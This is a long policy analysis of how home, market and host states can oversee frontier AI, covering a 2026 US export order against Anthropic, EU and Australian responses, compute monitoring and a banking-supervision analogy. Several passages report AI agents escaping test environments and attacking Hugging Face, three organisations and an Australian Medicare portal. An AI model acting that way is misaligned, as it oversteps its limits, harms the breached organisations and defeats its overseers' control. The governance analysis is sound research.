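The June order combined three links to the United States. It barred users based on their nationality, and it treated the model as an American product subject to export law. It took effect because Anthropic's managers, staff and assets were in the United States, where the government could enforce it through prosecution or fines.

| Change to the facts | Probable effect on the order |
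|---|---|
| A French company trains the model in France and runs it there | The United States has no developer at home to punish and only a weak claim over the product |
| Anthropic runs the model for foreign users from servers in Norway | Little change, because Anthropic must still obey and sending the weights to Norway is itself an export |
| All the users and employees are American | The order prohibits almost nothing |
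| Anthropic has already published the weights | The order comes too late, since export rules generally exclude published software and anyone can run a copy |

The order had practical force mainly because of where Anthropic has its headquarters. The product's origin gave the government a legal argument, and the users' nationality determined whom Anthropic could not serve. The location of the data centres hardly mattered, because the company had to stop serving foreign customers wherever its servers were. A rule that covered only servers in the United States would have let it keep serving those customers from servers abroad.

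The order also used a different test of nationality from the chip rules. The export regulations define a foreign person as someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or as an entity not incorporated there. A Californian subsidiary of a Chinese group would therefore seem to have counted as American under the order, provided that its foreign staff did not use the models. Under the chip rules, the same subsidiary would count as Chinese once it ordered chips for a data centre abroad, because its ultimate parent is Chinese.

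Because the order relied on export law, it did not cover Americans' use of the models at home. In *The Anthropic episode*, law professor Christakis finds no clear power that would have let the government stop that use. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to recalling a product. No US agency can recall AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against unsafe medicines. The government got a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not separate its American users from the rest.

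### Two readings of the "kill switch"

European politicians quickly described the order as a "kill switch" that Washington could use against them. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said it was a "wake-up call" and warned that countries dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former minister, complained that British hospitals and researchers had lost a model they were trying out. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* sees the order as part of a broader shift in which decisions about who may use frontier models move from open politics into national security.

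Christakis sees the order as a safety measure, possibly a mistaken one, rather than a "kill switch". The government first asked for a voluntary withdrawal that would have applied to Americans too, and Americans lost access along with everyone else. On this reading, the order singled out foreigners because export law distinguishes them from Americans. Christakis also criticises that distinction, since it shut out a French cyber-defender but did not address an American criminal.

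The disagreement is mostly about motive. Whether or not Washington wanted to harm Europe, its letter to one company led to a product being withdrawn from hospitals and companies around the world, and no other government could reverse the order. This is good evidence that a home state can cut off other countries.

The events of late June also weaken the argument that everyone was treated alike. From 26 June, approved American organisations could use Mythos while foreign partners in the same programme were still waiting for access, so for a few days the restriction did distinguish between Americans and foreigners.

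Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, the order was costly for the United States too. This may change as companies prepare for similar orders. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and whether their software sends requests to restricted models. If developers become able to sort users by nationality, a home state will be able to cut off foreigners at much less cost to its own economy.

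### Austria's proposal to host Anthropic

Austria has proposed hosting Anthropic. If the company moved its headquarters and place of incorporation to Vienna, Austria would become its home state, and the United States could no longer base orders on the parent company's nationality. The head office would be within reach of EU officials, but Anthropic's duties under the AI Act would stay much the same, because the Act already applies to models the company sells in the Union.

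A move would not change where Anthropic developed its existing models. Sending their weights to Austria would be an export, and BIS could block it with another letter. The United States could argue, as China did over Manus, that technology developed on its territory remains its concern after the company leaves.

The move could even make Anthropic more vulnerable under the definition used in June, because a parent company incorporated in Austria would itself be a foreign person. If the same order were in force, engineers in San Francisco might need a licence to share a new model with their own head office.

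If Anthropic kept training in American data centres, the United States would also remain the host state. Its claim to jurisdiction would weaken only as European staff trained new models in Europe, and even then the United States could restrict chip deliveries. Austria's offer would therefore achieve little unless much of the company's research and computing moved too.

### The voluntary testing framework

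President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It told agencies to set up a "voluntary framework" under which developers could give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the models early. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licence and, as Just Security notes, invoked no statute that could support one.

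*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done*, from the more right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. Their best evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company announced on 26 June but, at the government's request, limited to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to Axios.

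Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, strengthened this argument in July. When a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the June letter had not gone through a review by several departments, and said that such letters do not need one.

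In practice this comes close to licensing, since OpenAI presented its model, waited for approval and then released it. But a licensing law would normally include published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August without publishing it, so developers cannot easily tell what they have to show. The threat behind the framework comes from export law, so it should work best on companies with many foreign customers. It would put much less pressure on a developer that kept a model for internal use by American staff.

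Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to any country that hopes to rely on American oversight. Britain's institute helped test Fable before its launch, and a ban on sharing would leave such bodies dependent on what the US government chose to tell them.

The framework gives a home state access to a model before customers have it, which is earlier than a sales rule normally allows. But by then the model is finished or nearly finished. If officials find a dangerous ability, they can delay the release but cannot undo the training, and the developer may already have been using the model internally for months.

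### The EU's questions about escaped agents

The incidents behind the EU's inquiries happened before the models involved were released. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identifies one of the OpenAI models as a version of GPT-5.6 that the company had not yet released. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

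The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, carry out its own evaluation of a model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the Union. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers. These powers give the Commission a way to get information from a company in San Francisco without help from the US government.

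In October the Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. It also wanted to know whether the agents had harmed any organisation in the EU, since such harm would give the Union a claim as an affected state as well as a market.

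On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. Nobody had yet established a breach of the Act.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act's duties cover tests before release, because the Act exempts research. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument succeeds, a market state could examine part of a model's development abroad, which is much closer to overseeing training than banning sales would be. If it fails, the Commission may have to wait until a developer sells the model, even when an agent has already attacked a European company.

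The Commission's strongest sanction is also poorly suited to these incidents. Barring GPT-5.6 from the European market would cost OpenAI money, but it would not stop an unreleased agent in an American laboratory from breaking into a server in Paris. The Commission would have to hope that the threat of lost sales made OpenAI test its models more carefully.

Market states also find it far harder to keep a product available than to keep one out. In response to the June order, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that American restrictions should not discriminate against partners. The Commission could object to the loss of Fable, but the AI Act gave it no way to make Anthropic supply the model.

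### Australia's three-month wait

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was considering tougher rules for AI companies.

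Australia has a good claim to jurisdiction because the computer system and the harm were on its territory, but applying existing law is harder. Australian law makes unauthorised access to restricted data a crime, but prosecutors normally have to prove that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. If the agent acted against its instructions, perhaps nobody at OpenAI intended the access. The duty to report data breaches falls mainly on the organisation that holds the data, which cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed.

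California, OpenAI's home jurisdiction, might not have required a prompt report either. The state's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a breach with minor effects would probably fall outside that part of the definition. Any report the law did require would have gone to California, which has no duty under SB 53 to warn Australia.

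A wait of about three months gives a developer time to complete the 90-day training run used in earlier calculations. The developer could therefore have trained another model before an affected state learns of a problem, if the state learns of it only through its consequences. Requiring developers from any country to notify the victim's government within days would help, but Australia could enforce this against a foreign company only through its local business or with help from its home state.

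### Speed, information and power to stop

| | United States | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Home state | Market state | Affected state |
| Speed | Order three days after release | Requests about three months after OpenAI's disclosure | Notice about three months after the breach |
| Information obtained | Tests of the model and its new safeguards, with a promise of early access to later models | Company documents and written replies | Notice of the breach, after the event |
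| Power to stop | Ended access worldwide within hours | Can restrict a model in the Union, but has not done so in these cases | Could block its own systems or market, but not OpenAI's testing |
| Reception abroad | Strong criticism from Europe, but no obstruction | Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches | Few grounds for objecting to a claim over its own portal |

The United States acted fastest partly because it skipped steps that a careful regulator would want, such as publishing criteria and consulting allies. Some officials later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, according to a New York Times report that Christakis cites. The Commission has moved more slowly, but it has asked for evidence before deciding whether anyone broke the law. A supervisor of training would need something in between, such as a power to suspend a run for a few days while experts checked the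 facts.

The June order also gave the government information indirectly. To recover its models, Anthropic worked with government testers on the new safeguards and promised them earlier access, along with technical staff and computing power for their research. These commitments may be more useful for oversight than the order itself. But Anthropic made them in negotiations after a threat, so another administration could let them lapse, and they do not bind other developers.

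Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by prompting the model, much as any customer could have done, and the developers disclosed the agents' escapes. Neither the American nor the European government discovered its problem by monitoring a company or a data centre. Amazon supplies Anthropic's computing power, but its report does not show that an operator can detect dangerous training from inside a data centre.

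Foreign governments had little opportunity to obstruct the June 2026 order because the United States gave it to an American company, which carried it out from the United States. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, by contrast, the United States needed European companies to obey, and their own governments could tell them not to. Foreign governments' acceptance would matter much more if a home state wanted to inspect a training run in Malaysia or question an operator in Norway.

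The order also concerned access to finished models and would have been a poor way to stop their training. Anthropic kept the weights, and nothing in the published terms stopped its American employees from working on them. A similar BIS letter during a training run could keep foreign engineers away from the weights, possibly including people trying to make the model safer, while their American colleagues continued. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". Such a law could give the United States a direct power to halt a dangerous system at home, which export controls do not provide.

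## Technical evidence on what the company and the data centre can reveal

Companies brought the AI incidents of 2026 to governments' attention. Monitoring data centres might not have helped, because a data centre's operator sees only part of what its customers do. The operator can measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and can often tell whether they are training a model. The developer also knows why it is training the model, how the model performs in safety tests and how much computation the developer has used across all its sites. A regulator can therefore get fuller information from the developer but may be unable to check it, while the operator's records are harder for the developer to change.

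### What operators record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out the first full proposal for using operators as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Operators would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell them and cut off customers who break the rules, much as banks identify their customers and block suspicious payments. The researchers interviewed six operators and studied privacy policies, and found that operators already collect most of the data they would need, mainly for billing and maintenance.

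| Information | What the operator normally has | What the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Type and number at its own sites | Type and number at every site it uses |
| Duration | Hours billed to each customer | The full schedule of the run |
| Power | Consumption, sometimes for each server | Readings from the chips it rents |
| Network traffic | Volume, timing and destinations | The content as well |
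| Customer identity | Contract name, payment details, login addresses | Who actually makes the decisions |
| Total computation | An estimate for its own sites | The total for the whole run |
| Purpose and test results | At most, what the customer declares | Its plans and the results of any tests it ran |
| Use inside the company | Whether its own chips are running a model | Which staff use the model, and for what |

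According to Heim and colleagues, customers can falsify much of the identifying information in these records, but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing data on hardware. An operator is therefore more likely to be right about how much computing power it supplied than about who received it, which fits Malaysia's experience with its chip importers.

Operators normally cannot inspect a customer's code, data or model. A hardware feature called confidential computing could let a developer prove one fact about a run, such as the completion of a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. In 2024 this method had not yet been fully validated in commercial data centres.

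The proposal works less well when the operator is also the developer, as at Google and Meta, because the operator's records are then not an independent check. Heim and colleagues warn that close partnerships, such as Anthropic's with Amazon, also give both sides a reason to agree on false reports. They recommend outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that each operator's records cover only its own customers, so nobody automatically sees a developer's total across several operators.

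### Recognising a training run

A rule on training requires someone to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Frontier training keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with regular communication among them and little traffic to the outside. Heim and colleagues thought operators could recognise this pattern from ordinary measurements. They cited a classifier that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, but warned that research workloads are more uniform than commercial ones. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake led to a report to a regulator.

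*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From 930 five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models outside its training data. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip was updating the model's weights.

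An inspector with a power sensor might therefore be able to recognise training without seeing any of the customer's code. But the experiment covered one chip, and a data centre contains thousands that share power supplies and may be doing different things. Also, if 3% of harmless jobs looked like training, an operator that checked 1,000 would wrongly flag about 30. It could measure those jobs again, since a frontier run lasts weeks, but an unusual program might mislead the classifier every time.

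*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses physical readings that Nvidia chips always make available, so the check needs no extra sensors and does not slow the customer's work. By comparison, WAVE, a method that distinguishes types of inference, relies on detailed measurements that make programs 13 to 54 times slower, which no operator would accept for a run that costs many millions of dollars.

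A regulator could also ask a data centre's operator to account for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had not carried out a large training run, by showing that none of its workloads contributed to one and that together they added up to the full capacity of its data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the declared uses with power meters and devices that intercept data between chips.

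This is probably the strongest method in principle, because undeclared work would appear as a gap in the accounts. But it covers only data centres the regulator knows about, and someone has to install the meters with the host state's consent and guard them against tampering.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A regulator that bases jurisdiction on data centre location first has to know where the chips are. One way to find out is to send a chip a message from a server at a known location, called a landmark, and time the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so another computer cannot answer in its place.

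Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel from a landmark server to a chip and back, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in mainland China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that measurements from several landmarks narrow the area further, although indirect routes and congestion make the estimate less precise.

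*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* puts the accuracy typically at the level of a country, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the precision as relatively low. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the border in Johor, where the delay differs by a fraction of a millisecond.

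Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They rate the method as highly effective, but it works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse. People can also manipulate the delays or take control of a landmark. Congestion can delay replies from nearby chips, so a slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away. A very fast reply is much stronger evidence that it is close, because no signal travels faster than light.

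Inspectors can visit a site instead, but visits have weaknesses too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines actually run.

Researchers have built a rudimentary version of the delay check for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which uses delays to Nvidia's servers and will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The company's software for managing data centres, which Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) calls Fleet Intelligence, is opt-in, so an operator with something to hide can decline it.

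The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia staff privately told him the company could do the tracking. As drafted, the bill would allow facility inspections or company attestations in place of signal checks, so it might not lead to automatic tracking.

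In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three export-control bills. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If the Chip Security Act is another, location checks could soon become law.

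A location check, like the census of Megaspeed's chips, does not reveal who is using the chips. It could supply the per-country chip counts that caps like those in the Diffusion Rule require. But the results would go to the chipmaker, the exporter or the US government, and a host state would depend on them to share the results.

### Training across distant sites

Conventional training synchronises all the chips after every step. This requires extremely fast connections, so developers usually put the chips in one place. Newer methods train a separate copy of the model at each site for many steps, then combine the changes from all the copies.

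*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method on models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. The models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, and the method needed roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing internet connections between data centres can provide that bandwidth.

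*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over much slower connections. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained it over the ordinary internet. They computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, which the software had compressed by a factor of more than 146, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. In an earlier project, INTELLECT-1, the figure was 82% with a smaller model.

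| Run | Parameters | Participants or sites | Connection | Reported efficiency or quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, as reported by Lidin and colleagues | 10 billion | About 14 at its peak | Ordinary internet | 82% of the time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once | 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | 94.5% of the time spent computing |
| Google DeepMind | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2–5 gigabits per second | Quality equal to conventional training |

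Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, so it was well behind the frontier. Its training used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1/200 of 10^26, on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each of its 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text).

These experiments make a frontier training run across a few large sites plausible, but they do not show how much splitting the run would slow training or reduce the model's quality. Four big data centres would have better links than Covenant's participants and fewer copies of the model to combine, but they would also have to synchronise a much larger model.

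Less frequent communication makes it harder for a regulator to see that several jobs belong together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that operators could look at how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which addresses, but expects this to be difficult unless operators share information. Less frequent communication could also complicate the US rule on remote access, which counts "linked" data centres as one.

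### One run in four countries

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s at 40% of their theoretical speed, as in the earlier calculations:

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that rate, the run takes about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. If 25,000 of the chips are in each of four countries, each site performs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Time lost to communication would lengthen the run to 31 days at Covenant's efficiency and about 36 days at INTELLECT-1's.

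The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois count all the computation that goes into a model, so a developer has the same duties under them if it divides the run among several sites. But each host state can then see only part of the run. If all four host states had a threshold of 10^26 and counted only the computation on their own territory, each would find a run at a quarter of the threshold. If they used the EU's threshold of 10^25 instead, the share at each site would exceed it.

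Avellar and Grunewald calculate a customer's computation by multiplying the chips' peak speed by their utilisation, the seconds of use and the number of chips. An operator can take the seconds and the number of chips from its allocation logs and bills. If it doesn't know the utilisation, it can assume 100%, which here gives an upper limit of about 6.3 × 10^25 for each site. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed, the upper limit would be about 1.25 × 10^26. A cautious regulator would then investigate every site, although none had reached the threshold alone.

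If the developer rents all the chips under its own name, the four operators' bills add up to the total. The developer's home state could demand the training log, which records the same total, and check it against the bills. If one American cloud company runs all four sites, the United States could obtain every bill from that company, whereas a host state would have to ask the other three host states for theirs. Heim and colleagues suggest that American operators could report to the government of an allied country where the customer is domiciled, which would bring the records together there.

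Avellar and Grunewald propose that operators report each customer's computation twice a year, so a 29-day run could end months before anyone added up the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a faster scheme by Egan and Heim, in which operators track chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. With a warning at a tenth of 10^26, each operator in the example would report after about 12 days, with more than two weeks of the run left.

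A rule based on capacity, like the US one on remote access, would cover all four sites before training started, since each has about 33 times the computing power of that rule's threshold. But capacity thresholds can also be too high. President Biden's 2023 order set the reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. At 16-bit precision, even the undivided cluster of 100,000 H100s would have fallen just short of that.

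If the developer conceals its role, the evidence changes as follows:

| Record | Developer acts openly | Developer conceals its role |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's training log | Shows the total directly | Missing, false or available only through a search |
| Operators' bills | Add up to 10^26 for one customer | Appear to show four customers with 2.5 × 10^25 each |
| Power and chip readings | Confirm that the chips were training | Still suggest training, but not for whom |
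| Network records | Show regular exchanges between the sites | May show the same exchanges, if someone compares them |
| Payments and ownership | Lead to the developer | May lead to it after an investigation |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises regulators to assume that one actor may be behind several cloud customers. Seferis and Fist (2025), cited in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that regulators can detect a training run split across operators if each operator can first recognise training on its own machines. The operators or their governments would then have to compare results across borders, perhaps through a system like the one banks use to share signs of fraud. These comparisons could produce false matches, because unrelated companies may start training at about the same time.

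The home state can also question the developer's engineers and protect employees who report violations. But an investigation needs a reason for suspicion, which might first come from a host state's records.

### Halting a run and controlling copies

An order from the home state to the developer could stop all four sites at once, if the managers obey. An operator can stop only the machines it runs, and a host state can stop only those on its territory.

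Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for operators to revoke a customer's access, since operators already do so in ordinary business, but they give no figure for how long it takes. The technical step probably takes minutes once staff have the order. The legal decision is likely to take much longer. The example run adds about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP every day, so a two-week dispute would let the developer complete almost half of the training. A shutdown on suspicion would be faster, but it could seriously harm an innocent customer if the classifier was wrong.

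Closing one site might only slow the run. Douillard and colleagues designed their system so that when one group of chips fails, the others continue. In a simulation with eight groups and 1.2 million chips, each failing on average once a year, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training. The system was designed for hardware faults, but a government shutdown would have a similar effect. If one of the four host states closed its site halfway through the run, the other three could finish about five days late. The method also needs a central program to combine the groups' updates. This program runs on ordinary processors, so the country that hosts it may have more influence than its share of the AI chips suggests.

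Checkpoints can also create gaps in the records. If the developer moves a checkpoint of a half-trained model to a fifth country, the operator there will see only the remaining 5 × 10^25 FLOP. To count the whole run, a regulator needs either the developer's record of the model's history or the earlier operators' bills.

Once training is complete, shutting down the original data centres does not disable copies elsewhere. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Covenant-72B, for example, occupies about 144 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which fits in the memory of two H100s. A frontier model would need more chips, but still only a tiny fraction of the cluster that trained it, so they would fall below thresholds designed to find training runs.

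Operators can close a customer's account if they know the customer is running a forbidden copy of a model. But Heim and colleagues found that operators could not block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that chips issue receipts for the models they run. These receipts could show that a model had passed required tests, but only chips with this feature would issue them.

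The home state can still order the developer to delete its copies, name everyone who received one and stop helping those recipients. But if a thief or an unknown customer has taken a copy, investigators in any country have to find it before they can seize the servers it is on, and the records of the original training run may be of little help.

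## Theory and experience of dividing supervision between states

If the rules in a home or host state become expensive enough, a developer may leave. States could make leaving less attractive by supervising developers together. Bank and shipping regulators have tried joint supervision in their own industries for decades, with mixed results.

### The cost of moving

The economic argument is that a company relocates when a rule costs it more than moving would. Suppose the rule costs a developer *c* dollars a year more at home than the rules abroad would, and the developer expects to bear this cost for *T* years. If moving costs *M* dollars in total, then, ignoring interest, the developer gains by leaving when:

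c × T > M

If staying under a state's supervision cost a company an extra $20 million a year for five years, it could justify spending up to $100 million to leave. That would easily cover incorporating in another country, but not the loss of a data centre worth several billion dollars. A basis for jurisdiction is therefore stronger when it is tied to something the company would find hard to move or give up.

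If jurisdiction depends on where a company has its headquarters, the main obstacles to moving are researchers who may refuse to go and investors who may prefer a legal system they know. Founders' personal ties can also give the old home state leverage over the company after it has left, as they did with Manus.

A data centre rule constrains the owner of the building much more than the tenant. The owner cannot move the building or its power supply abroad, but the tenant can rent chips elsewhere when its lease ends, if enough are available. The owner can still build its next data centre in another country, so a strict host state might keep its existing sites but gradually lose its share of new ones.

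When a state regulates AI sold in its market, a developer can escape the rules only by giving up its sales there, because its customers stay where they are. That loss would be large in the United States or the European Union and small in most other countries.

A company gains no regulatory advantage by moving to a country with the same rules. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments and companies will have to weigh the risk of regulatory arbitrage (companies seeking out laxer rules) against the risk of fragmented rules. Countries with similar interests may form clubs to harmonise their laws, but Lancieri expects the high stakes to push governments towards isolation.

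### The California effect

A state with a large market can sometimes spread its rules without any agreement. The "California effect" occurs when companies follow a Californian rule everywhere because making a separate product for California would cost more. According to the legal scholar Anu Bradford, this requires a large market, a capable regulator, a preference for strict rules, a target of regulation that companies cannot easily move and a product that they cannot cheaply split into two versions.

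Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, used these conditions in August 2022 to estimate which AI rules would spread:

| Californian rule | Estimated chance of spreading | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety features for models trained on Californians' personal data | About 80% | Developers cannot reliably remove Californians from their data, and training a second model would be expensive |
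| Safety features for models above a threshold of training computation | About 20% | Little public demand, and developers could sell California an earlier, less-trained version |
| Rules based on risk, like those then proposed in the EU | About 80% | Some parts would probably spread from the EU anyway, and a Californian version would reinforce them |

These are personal judgements, and one of the reasons for the low estimate is now out of date, because California, New York and Illinois have all since adopted a computation threshold. Selling Californians an earlier, weaker version would also help a developer less than Josephson expected, because SB 53 would still require the developer to publish its safety framework.

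Josephson thought that a rule based on where a model was built or trained would be easy to evade. At the time, Google listed no data centres in California but had two in Nevada and one in Oregon. A threshold that applied to every model entering California would be much harder to avoid by moving training elsewhere.

The California effect depends on access to customers, which limits its use for overseeing training. Bradford observes that the EU has exported its product standards more successfully than its human rights norms, because it can keep a product out of its market more easily than it can police conduct abroad. Overseeing a model that a developer uses only internally is more like policing conduct abroad.

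### Home and host supervisors in banking

Bank supervisors had to decide much earlier how to oversee one company in several countries. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), known as the Basel Concordat, replaced a 1975 agreement between supervisors from leading economies. Its two basic principles are that no foreign bank establishment should escape supervision and that the supervision should be adequate.

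The Concordat divides supervision by subject and by legal form. Solvency means a bank's assets cover its debts, and liquidity means it can pay them when they fall due.

| Foreign establishment | Who supervises solvency | Who supervises liquidity |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, legally part of the parent bank | Mainly the home supervisor | Mainly the host supervisor |
| Subsidiary, a separate company that the bank owns or mostly owns | Both | Mainly the host supervisor |
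| Joint venture of several owners | Normally the country of incorporation | The country of incorporation |

The home supervisor must also examine the bank's worldwide business as a whole (consolidated supervision), but host supervisors remain responsible for the establishments on their territory. Each side must tell the other immediately about serious problems.

The Concordat also covers inadequate supervision. If the host's supervision is inadequate, the home supervisor should extend its own or discourage the bank from operating there. If the home supervision is inadequate, the host can impose conditions on the bank or forbid it to operate. But the Concordat is a set of recommendations, not a treaty, and the Basel Committee acknowledged that holding companies and bank secrecy laws could leave gaps in supervision.

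### The collapse of BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) fell into those gaps. It had a holding company in Luxembourg and two main banks, one incorporated there and the other in the Cayman Islands, according to a report by Hong Kong's Commissioner of Banking. It ran most of its global business from London.

*The Regulators*, a chapter of the 1992 report on BCCI by US Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown, explains why nobody supervised the whole group. Luxembourg did not, because BCCI did little banking there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed, and the Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank that other supervisors should watch. Different auditors examined the Luxembourg and Cayman parts. BCCI also secretly bought American banks through front men after regulators stopped it from buying them openly.

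In 1988 several countries' supervisors formed a "college" to coordinate their work on BCCI. But when BCCI's auditors told the Bank of England in early 1990 that they had found evidence of fraud and large losses, the Bank tried to keep BCCI open with money from the government of Abu Dhabi. It withheld information that the US Federal Reserve had asked for, which delayed the American investigation by about eight months. It also let BCCI move its headquarters, officers and records to Abu Dhabi, where foreign investigators could not reach them. Supervisors closed BCCI in July 1991, when a New York prosecutor was close to indicting it.

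The Bank of England rejected the senators' conclusions as having "no factual basis", according to the International Compliance Association's *The BCCI Scandal*. A British inquiry under Lord Bingham blamed the Bank for mistakes but found no conspiracy. The Independent quotes Bingham's view that the Bank had "considerably exaggerated the conditions to be met before it can act". The Bank therefore had more power than it used, so BCCI's structure does not explain the whole failure.

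The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) require a capable home supervisor to oversee the whole group. Both home and host supervisors must consent before a bank opens an establishment abroad, and the home supervisor must be able to gather information from that establishment. The host may refuse entry if any of these conditions is not met. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that the new standards would be difficult to implement and still left gaps that banks could use.

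### How far banking resembles AI training

A developer could easily copy BCCI's structure by incorporating in one country, placing its managers in a second and training in several others. Each host might then assume that another government was watching the whole training run. Consolidated supervision would require one state to add up the developer's computation across all countries. The rule of double consent would require a developer to get approval from both its home state and the host state before it rented a large cluster abroad.

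The loss of BCCI's records shows the risk of basing jurisdiction on headquarters alone. A developer that moved its head office during an investigation could take its training logs and test results with it, but a host state that had kept its own copies would lose less evidence.

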